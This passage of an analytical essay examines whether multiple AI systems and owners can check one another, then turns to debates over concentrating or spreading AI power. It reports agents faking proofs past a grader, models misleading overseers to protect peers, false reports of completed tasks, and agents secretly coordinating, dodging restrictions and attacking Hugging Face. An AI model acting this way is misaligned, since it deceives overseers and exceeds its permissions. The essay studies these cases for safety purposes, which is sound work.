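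This is stronger than relying on similar chatbots to correct one another, because the auditor has a different owner, job and values from the system it audits, and its owner has the legal power to act on what it finds. But the comparison with constitutional government has a weak point. In the Federalist essay that Evans and colleagues cite, separated powers hold because ambitious officials defend their own offices. An AI auditor has no career to protect, so its resistance has to come from its training or from the people who run it. A labour department might also license its auditor from the company that built the hiring algorithm. The two systems would then have different instructions but the same underlying model, and models used as judges tend to overrate others from their own company.

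### Noticing faults and reporting them

An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that agents can notice misconduct quickly and still fail to stop it. Davide Paglieri and colleagues gave 100 agents, all copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems to work on together. The agents could post on a public board, message one another, and read a shared library of every proof the automatic grader had accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that the agents had solved 37 problems in just under an hour when one of them found a flaw in the grader. Within another 27 minutes, agents had got fake proofs past the grader for the remaining 34 problems.

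Nine agents ignored the rule against cheating, and five broke it after hesitating. Another 24 refused to cheat and objected, and 62 never noticed what was happening. The five that hesitated had seen the grader accept fake proofs without any penalty. They also had little to gain from honest work, because the first agent to submit a proof removed that problem from the pool.

The objectors warned other agents, posted public complaints, sent bug reports to the organisers and suggested ways to fix the grader. At least one stopped work in protest. Some of the agents that cheated also reported the flaw. Nearly two-thirds of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating opposed it, but they could not stop it. Nobody was reading the complaints during the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof or penalise whoever had submitted it.

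According to the technology news site tbreak, Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They recommend graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes, drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources and whom Evans and colleagues also cite. Her work fills a gap in the argument for mutual checking, because noticing a fault protects people only if someone has the authority and time to act. A labour department would have the authority, but an audit that takes weeks would be too slow to stop a failure that takes 27 minutes.

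The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. It also argues that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating, which is only partly right. The first agent would still have found the flaw, but fewer agents would have cheated, because the others learned the method from the shared library. The share of agents that objected may be higher than in ordinary use. One of them wrote that the problems were there to test the agents' alignment, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better.

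Other experiments have found models protecting one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues put eight models in situations where doing an assigned job honestly would lead to another model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent this, but all eight sometimes tried to protect the other model, for instance by giving misleading assessments. They did so more often when the other model had a record of cooperation. Some behaved properly only when they expected people to be watching.

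Kahn (2026) notes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that many companies are starting to have one agent supervise another. Such a supervisor may not report poor work if it expects the report to lead to a shutdown. One of the eight models, Claude Haiku 4.5, tended to refuse the job openly and explain why. The audit still does not get done, but people can see the refusal and assign the work to something else.

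The scenarios were artificial, and artificial scenarios have misled researchers before. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind re-examined earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid their own shutdown. The behaviour almost disappeared when the prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the work on models protecting other models, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not include that emphasis.

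A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the main finding but cast doubt on the idea that models are loyal to their own kind. The models it tested were about as protective of a human employee who might be fired as of an agent that might be shut down. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain both. Such reluctance is less alarming than solidarity among machines, but it would distort an audit just as much. If this explanation is correct, AI auditors may be more honest when they do not know what will happen to the system they are assessing.

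Models from different developers also behave differently, so the choice of auditor matters:

- *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* gave shutdown decisions to four older models. Their responses ranged from overriding the decision to refusing on ethical grounds to complying fully.
- *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* staged realistic cases of misconduct and found that model families differ widely in how often they report it to outsiders without instructions.
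- *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* put models in charge of a subordinate AI that would not comply. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor claimed false success. All the others made threats, and those from two developers also reported that the task was complete when it was not.

### Whether misconduct is independent

Several auditors, like several voters, are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Researchers have mostly measured shared mistakes about facts. The safety argument depends on whether two systems will misbehave in the same circumstances, and there is less evidence about that. The agents in the DeepMind experiment had identical parameters, yet some cheated while others objected, so even copies can differ enough for one to catch another. The differences between developers also suggest that one system can catch another.

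Agents can also lose their independence during a task. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment may be correlated across agents when it arises from the material they encounter. Every agent that browsed the DeepMind library saw the same evidence that cheating worked and went unpunished. An auditor that reads the same messages as the agents it watches can be influenced in the same way, so it may need separate sources of information as well as separate training.

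### When agents form a group that nobody planned

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote.

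On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them fully isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. While looking, they found they could leave messages for other agents, and one of them set up a message board. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

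The group mainly aimed to get passing scores on impossible tasks, and it organised itself to do this. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs, and other agents passed parts of these on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that coordinator. The agents adopted conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, though coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. METR concludes that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone.

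One of these projects grew into the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, which about 700 agents joined. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% quickly took part. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group. They spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained their answers, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

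The incident is strong evidence that agents can form a working collective that nobody intended, even when their developer tries to keep them apart. It is much weaker evidence about whether rival models would keep one another in check. OpenAI built all the models involved, and most of the activity came from a single unreleased one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same inquiry, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The 90% figure also describes an unusual group, since the agents on the board were a small share of those OpenAI had launched, and many had come to it while looking for a way to cheat.

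METR's inquiry itself used AI to audit AI. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. In one search, it found 96 records that agents had tampered with but missed several others, including the record of the agent that had started the message board. The investigators could not have covered so much material in six days without AI, but they found the gaps only because people checked some of the results.

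Paglieri and colleagues contrast their own experiment, where many agents objected, with recent cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and showed little dissent. Clark concludes that developers should give agents an open channel and monitor it. This seems sensible, since agents may otherwise create their own channels. He describes an earlier incident, in June 2026, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, and they used the wiki to pool answers and discuss ways around their restrictions. But an open channel helps only if someone responds to what agents post there, and complaints in the DeepMind experiment went unread.

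AI agents can collude without exchanging messages. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. The algorithms sent no messages, so monitoring their communications could not have exposed them. The paper suggests looking for suspicious patterns in transactions instead, such as supposedly independent agents that trade in circles.

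For now, agents' limited social skills make large conspiracies harder. Anthropic reports that agents work together well when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear results. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. The agents at OpenAI partly got around this problem by appointing coordinators. The same weakness makes mutual checking harder, because systems that audit one another are equals of this kind.

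### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Suppose a job passes through 20 agents in turn, and each does its part correctly 99% of the time. If any error spoils the result, the whole job succeeds only about 82% of the time. Malicious users can exploit the difference between what each agent does and what the agents do together. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past a model's safeguards by dividing a campaign among several agents, so that no agent was given the whole plan. An auditor checking the agents one at a time might have approved all of them.

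Hammond and colleagues sort such problems into three kinds in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goals. Conflict is harmful competition among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors, which *The AI risk repository* (2024) explains in similar terms:

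| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not |
| Network effects | A small change spreads through connected systems |
| Selection pressures | Competition rewards harmful behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Feedback loops make the system unpredictable |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on |
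| Emergent agency | The group gains abilities or goals that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Links between agents give attackers new openings |

The DeepMind experiment had at least three of these. Most agents did not know about the flaw, the fake proofs spread through a shared library, and the rules rewarded whoever submitted first. None of the three is a property of a single agent, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that tests of individual agents cannot predict how a group will fail. This is a serious objection to the premise that a group of acceptable agents will itself be acceptable. Testing individual agents is still useful, because an agent that cheats when alone is unlikely to behave better in a group.

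Measures against one kind of failure can make another more likely. Agents trained to cooperate should coordinate better, but they may also collude more easily. Agents trained as rivals should be more willing to expose one another, but the risk of conflict between them is greater. Evans and colleagues accept this risk when they propose to build conflict into AI institutions. They do not explain what would happen if a public system and a private one each found the other at fault. A constitution needs a court or some other body to settle such disputes.

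### Capability spread across a network

Groups can also have abilities that none of their members has. Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general capability may appear in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills before any single model has it. In their example, one agent plans a financial report. It has a second agent find market news and company filings, a third extract figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth run code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

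The reasons to expect such networks are mainly economic. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough, and developers build specialised ones to meet the demand. Standard communication protocols make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues think a network could become generally capable gradually, as it gains skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow or physical jobs for a collective of agents that sets the goals.

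The example illustrates the hypothesis better than it supports it. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code can do all four jobs, and in tests with equal budgets teams often do no better than one agent. General capability may therefore appear first in a single model. But the hypothesis could hold even if networks do not always outperform single agents. If companies connect agents because it is cheap and convenient, the network may still be able to do things that nobody has tested.

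The developer of a single model can test its abilities before release and decide whether it meets some definition of AGI. A patchwork might have no clear point at which it becomes AGI, because it has no single developer or release date and its abilities change whenever someone adds an agent or a tool. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate intensively. If the change is continuous, any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, so they would also track how fast collective ability is growing.

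They propose four layers of defence. The first, market design, sets the rules for how agents deal with one another. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment whose operator would monitor every connection to the outside world. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on high-risk work, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay higher fees, because the duplicates make it harder for others to find what they need. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop activity if traffic between agents surged.

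The second layer is the safety of each agent. To enter the market, an agent would have to resist manipulation, allow authorised overseers to stop it, and leave records that people can audit. The third layer is monitoring. Trained people with the power to intervene would watch the whole system for signs of risk, search for weaknesses, and trace the causes of failures. The fourth layer is regulation, which would include rules on liability when many agents contribute to a harm, insurance priced by risk, taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power, and common international standards.

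Tomašev and colleagues suggest that overseers might find it easier to regulate visible transactions between agents than to align the opaque internal workings of a single AGI. The July incident gives this some support, since the agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read afterwards. A circuit breaker that responded to sudden traffic between agents might also have stopped them early. But its designers would have needed to know where to monitor, and OpenAI expected no traffic at all. The proposed market also starts from the kind of isolation that failed in July.

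The proposal has other difficulties, some of which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so could also let them escape. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the volume of decisions. Safety checks cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers pay more for certified safety. The layers of safeguards also back one another up only if they fail for different reasons. AI systems would judge whether agents had fulfilled their contracts and whether they should lose their deposits. If those judges shared a blind spot with the agents, several safeguards could fail together. The proposal therefore depends on AI systems failing independently, as does the argument that they can check one another.

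Somebody would also have to run the market and control who enters it. A 2026 essay from RAND, an American research institute, argues that much of AI is already beyond such control. It describes millions of models, agents and applications behind the frontier that spread faster than governments can track. It says machines amplify even ordinary intelligence because they are fast, cheap to run and easy to copy, and have extraordinary memories. The essay argues that as these systems multiply and coordinate, they collectively gain abilities that no single model has. It calls this a distributed superintelligence and says it is already here.

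Millions of separate applications are not a "superintelligence" as *From AGI to ASI* defines it, because existing at the same time does not make them a system that outperforms large groups of experts. The essay's point about governance does not depend on that word, however. Neither rules for a few leading laboratories nor a market open only to registered agents will reach people who run open-weight models on their own hardware.

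The same problem would limit public auditors. A labour department can require a company to submit its hiring algorithm for inspection. But if harm comes from a shifting network of agents with many owners, there may be no one who can submit the whole system, and auditing each part separately could miss the fault.

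## Whether spreading AI among many owners is safer

Spreading AI among many owners makes it harder to inspect, but also makes it harder for any one owner to dominate the rest. People who disagree about the right number of owners usually disagree about whether it is worse for a few people to gain too much power through AI or for too many people to gain the ability to do serious damage with it.

In a July 2026 essay, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam contrasts two visions of a safe future. In the singleton world, one extremely powerful AI keeps people safe because the most trustworthy developers built it first and designed it well. In the plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from capable users, resilient decentralised systems, and checks and balances. He prefers the plural world, though he expects it to be as messy as democracy.

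Nick Bostrom's original idea of a singleton is much wider. His definition in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) requires only a single top-level agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. That agency could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. A singleton can also contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

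Some arrangements therefore fit both visions. Thousands of companies building AI under one global authority would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though most users would see a plural world. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI is not a singleton as long as some government can break it up.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He adds that a plural world may not last, because a state or company that gained a decisive lead could form a singleton on its own terms. A singleton created in advance might share the benefits more fairly. The great drawback is that nothing outside a bad singleton can correct it. When one of many states fails, the others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or inspire reform.

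### The argument for many owners

Naam argues mainly from history that over-concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, while plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for people's welfare and freedom. He concludes that anyone who wants to centralise AI must provide extremely strong evidence that it is an exception. In a November interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) also argued that broad access to AI gives defenders the tools to secure their own systems, and that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several).

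The historical evidence about tyranny is strong, but it concerns governments, armies and police more than the ownership of a technology. It is also better evidence for rivalry between states than for access for everyone. The dictatorships of the last century had rivals that could fight them, outperform them or shelter their refugees. A singleton would have no such rivals, which is a good reason to fear it. But rival states also fought two world wars and, at the peak of the Cold War, together had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

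Naam compares AI to the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, not to nuclear weapons. He cites a papal bull of 1501 in which Alexander VI called for full control of the presses because they could spread evils as well as useful books. The example is a fair warning that rulers may call a technology dangerous when it mainly threatens them. But unlike a printed book, an AI agent can act as well as instruct, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

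AI could also make power easier to seize. Someone who takes over a country normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, but advanced AI could do part of their work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western efforts to build AGI, concludes that a merger would increase the risk of a coup. A single project would have no Western rival of similar ability and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems. Fewer outside experts could detect a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency in a model to serve a particular person or group. The project would also probably work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

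Wider access to AI brings a different political danger, because a smaller group could sabotage an election or a power grid. But disrupting a government is easier than replacing it, and a small group would struggle to hold on to power if its opponents had similar AI. Spreading AI among several owners is probably the safer choice for preventing a lasting dictatorship.

Markets may not keep AI spread out on their own. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur describe current models as largely interchangeable and easy to switch between, which supports Naam's claim that there is no natural monopoly. They expect competition to push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. But companies may invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and Narayanan and Kapur expect the leading developers to seek durable profits by selling products that customers cannot easily leave.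 For example, a hospital might take years to replace an AI system that ran its records, billing and appointments, even though it could change its chatbot in an afternoon.

A financial crash could also reduce the number of owners. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that unless regulators act first, dominant companies could absorb their rivals, as happened in the railway busts.

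Very high training costs don't necessarily leave only one owner. Forethought points out that a second project can be profitable if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. In a $120 billion market, for example, two companies that split the revenue can both make money if training costs $50 billion, but only one can if it costs $80 billion. Three companies already appear to supply most of the enterprise market for language models, so the most likely outcome is a few large owners. Naam considers competition among several closed developers much less risky than a single laboratory, and sees open-weight models as a further improvement.

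### One project or several

The main argument for having fewer developers is that competition discourages caution. A company that spends six more months testing a model may lose customers, staff and investment to one that does not. A single Western project would remove most of this pressure, though teams inside it might still compete. But Forethought notes that rivals also scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Governments could also regulate competition between the companies without merging them.

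A merger might calm or intensify the race between the United States and China. Pooling Western computing power could give the US a longer lead, and a country two years ahead can pause for one and still be ahead. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan. A US government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment.

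The effect on theft is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on protecting them. But it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to secure than several smaller projects combined.

Forethought concludes, with little confidence, that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That judgement depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought the risk was much higher, and believed a merger would reduce it even slightly, could accept most of the analysis and still favour a single project.

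### Dangerous abilities in many hands

A more general argument against wide access comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics or confiscate glass, but sooner or later the method would become known and somebody would use it.

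Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

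Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive group, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. Punishment would not deter them, and a technology that let each of them destroy a city would be too dangerous for everyone to have.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Naam points out that the overwhelming majority of past technologies have improved people's lives, but this is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. If each of 100 major inventions had a 1% chance of being a black ball, there would still be a 37% chance that all 100 were survivable,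 and only civilisations that had survived could examine their record.

The remedies Bostrom describes would concentrate power to an extreme degree. He imagines stopping individuals with a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He also describes a global institution that could force states to comply. He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers.

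Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This condition leaves out much of what worries Bostrom. A world with a model that could help a few hundred people start pandemics that killed 15% of humanity would be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, but it would not meet Naam's condition, because people would start the pandemics and humanity would survive. Someone who fully shared Naam's fear of tyranny could still want the developer to keep that model's weights secret.

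Naam also wants the evidence for centralising to go beyond hypotheticals. That is reasonable for most technologies but too strict for extinction risks, because nobody could produce a precedent. A fairer rule would put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes an irreversible step. This would count against creating a singleton, which Bostrom thinks might be permanently stable, and against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies.

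### When each owner can act alone

More owners can mean more danger even when all of them are careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If the step is harmful, one member who mistakenly thinks otherwise is enough to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member. For example, many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm, imported one or two dozen, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

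If each of N agents has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be beneficial, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous release safe. If each may act alone, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If three of the five must agree, it is

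10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%

A single developer deciding alone would release the model 10% of the time. One owner is therefore safer than five who act independently, but more than ten times as likely to make the mistake as five who decide by majority vote. This is because a majority vote follows the middle judgement, whereas the most optimistic one decides the outcome when everyone can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem.

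Real developers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because their models make many of the same errors and the developers may use the same safety tests. A simple way to account for this is to assume that all five developers make the same judgement in some fraction of cases and judge independently in the rest. That fraction equals the correlation between any two developers' mistakes.

| Correlation | Any developer may release | Three of five must agree |
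|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, acting alone becomes less dangerous and voting protects less, until the five developers behave like one. At a correlation of 0.5, requiring a majority still reduces the risk from 25% to about 5%. But nearly all the remaining risk comes from mistakes that all five make together, so adding voters of the same kind would barely reduce it.

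The curse arises even when everyone acts for the common good, and racing makes it worse. A company that suspects its model is dangerous may release it anyway because it expects a rival to do the same. If this pressure raised each developer's chance of a dangerous release from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five independent developers released a dangerous model would be 67%.

Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. Suppose each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe release dangerous. If any of the five could veto it, they would block it 41% of the time, compared with less than 1% under majority voting. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

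Developers who cannot hold a vote can still reduce the risk by being more cautious than they would be alone. In one version of the model, the true values of possible initiatives vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each agent's estimate has a random error with the same standard deviation. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but the threshold should rise to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four.

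Discovery often depends on dissenters, and they can still disagree openly under a rule of deferring to the majority before acting. Bostrom and colleagues summarize the rule as "comply in action, defy in thought". A researcher could keep investigating an unpopular idea, or argue publicly for releasing a model, without releasing it alone. They discuss a possible counterexample, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed it. In response, they suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a vote could include people outside the small group able to act.

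### Open-weight models, attack and defence

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone with suitable hardware act alone. The AI industry is divided over whether this is wise. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter calling for wider use of models that institutions can download and modify. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) reports that more than 270 had signed by 3 August.

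Many of the signatories stood to benefit. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*, a newsletter article that supports the letter, says that all of them either make open-weight models or sell something that goes with them. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that models run on, and the security company CrowdStrike gains if defenders have AI as good as the attackers'. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for the letter's position, though that position may still be right.

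The strongest argument for wide access is that AI can help far more organisations secure their own software systems. Partly for this reason, Naam expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but he expects intrusions to get worse in the near term because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do. Suppose AI finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use, and 95% of them install the fix within a month. The other 500 remain exposed to anyone who can find the same flaw.

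Naam adds that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards, not from open-weight models. The attack on Hugging Face also came from a developer's own closed system. Both are evidence that keeping weights secret does not prevent attacks, but they do not show that publishing weights is safe. Attackers may prefer closed models because they are more capable. Attacks with open models may also be undercounted, because a company can see misuse on its own servers but not what a downloaded copy is doing. A company can also suspend an abusive user or repair a safeguard, while an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards permanently.

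Defence is likely to benefit less in biology than in software, where companies can distribute a fix in hours. A vaccine takes much longer to develop, make and deliver. Bostrom suggests reducing the risk of engineered pandemics by having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. A closed AI model works similarly, because millions of people can use it while its developer can still refuse dangerous requests.

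Wide access therefore does not always require wide ownership, though relying on a company has drawbacks. Truthout notes that owners of closed models can hide flaws, monitor users, raise prices or withdraw the service. Open weights protect users against all of these, which is a good reason to publish models whose misuse society can withstand. For a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, the danger outweighs these benefits. If a model mainly threatens software, its developer could give defenders early access and publish the weights once the defenders have had time to fix vulnerabilities.

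### Slowing down together

Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of frontier AI companies released another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

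A company can let in outside evaluators regardless of how many competitors it has, but coordinating the pace of AI development gets harder with each additional developer. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them kept it would be 59% with five developers and 12% with twenty. A breach by a company far behind the leaders might not matter much, so the important number is how many developers could catch up during a slowdown. Publishing the weights of strong models raises that number by giving every developer a better starting point.

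Some critics suspect the leading companies' motives. Tursor (2026), in *[A Necessary Abomination] Freeze the Board*, accepts that the danger may be real but asks why the leaders want to slow down just as their advantage is under threat. According to the blog post, smaller models are beating frontier systems at specialised tasks, researchers are finding ways to train models across distributed hardware, and governments are building their own infrastructure. If this is right, the leaders have a commercial reason to slow everyone down, but more and more developers will have to agree to a slowdown. Limits on the largest training runs would be fairer than licences that keep newcomers out, because the limits would restrict the leaders first.

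Large groups have sometimes managed to pause research that no single owner controlled. Bostrom and colleagues describe how American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Pausing AI would be harder because companies have invested enormous sums and a slowdown might have to last much longer than a few months.

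### Few developers under many overseers

The five-developer example suggests separating the ability to build a dangerous model from the right to decide whether to release it. A few companies could compete to build frontier models while a larger group of independent overseers decided by majority vote what those companies could train or release. Less capable models could stay open to everyone.

Forethought describes two designs that combine central control with competition. In one, a single project does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models close to the best available with private companies, which adapt them and sell access. In the other, several projects compete but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the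 effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit the developer's lead but still reward it for staying ahead. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project that governments would run together.

Each overseer should be able to commission its own tests, and some should employ people who have never worked for the companies they oversee, so that the overseers reach their judgements separately. Truthout warns that government-backed management of frontier AI could make a few companies indispensable for defining the technology's dangers and writing the rules. Outside experts would make overseers less dependent on those companies, but the experts would need access to the companies' best models.

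Whether one AI project or several would be safer depends largely on what would happen if a developer defied its overseers. Forethought doubts that a single project would respect checks and balances once it had enormous power, because those checks would be a matter of policy and the project could survive without them. With several developers, a government can more credibly threaten to shut one down because it can still rely on the others. That favours keeping at least a few competitors, even if this leads to some racing. Both approaches would still depend heavily on the US government, and a government that could not regulate several companies would probably run a single project badly too.

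## Pooling the perspectives and resources of nations

Oversight that depends on one government fails if that government loses interest or serves only itself, which is a reason to involve others. Nations can pool evidence about AI, the testing of models, computing power and money, the models themselves, and decisions. Sharing decisions can greatly limit a government's freedom of action, while sharing evidence barely limits it. By late 2026, governments had shared far more evidence than decisions.

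### Evidence

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common account of what AI can do and how it might cause harm. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. One of its findings is that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a good test result is weaker evidence that a model will behave well afterwards.

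The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and include a finding in the report only if it has broad scientific support. They report that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. They also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A fuller report is due in 2027.

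Requiring broad support makes the panel's findings credible but delays them. The panel warns that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The rule will tend to leave out early warnings that only some experts accept, though the panel could publish these separately as minority views.

In July 2026, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a discussion of the year's AI summits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the participants' views without naming them. Some saw growing international agreement about AI's risks, partly because the two reports cover many of the same issues. But the reports' agreement adds less confidence than agreement between two separate investigations would, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and both groups review much of the same research.

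### Testing

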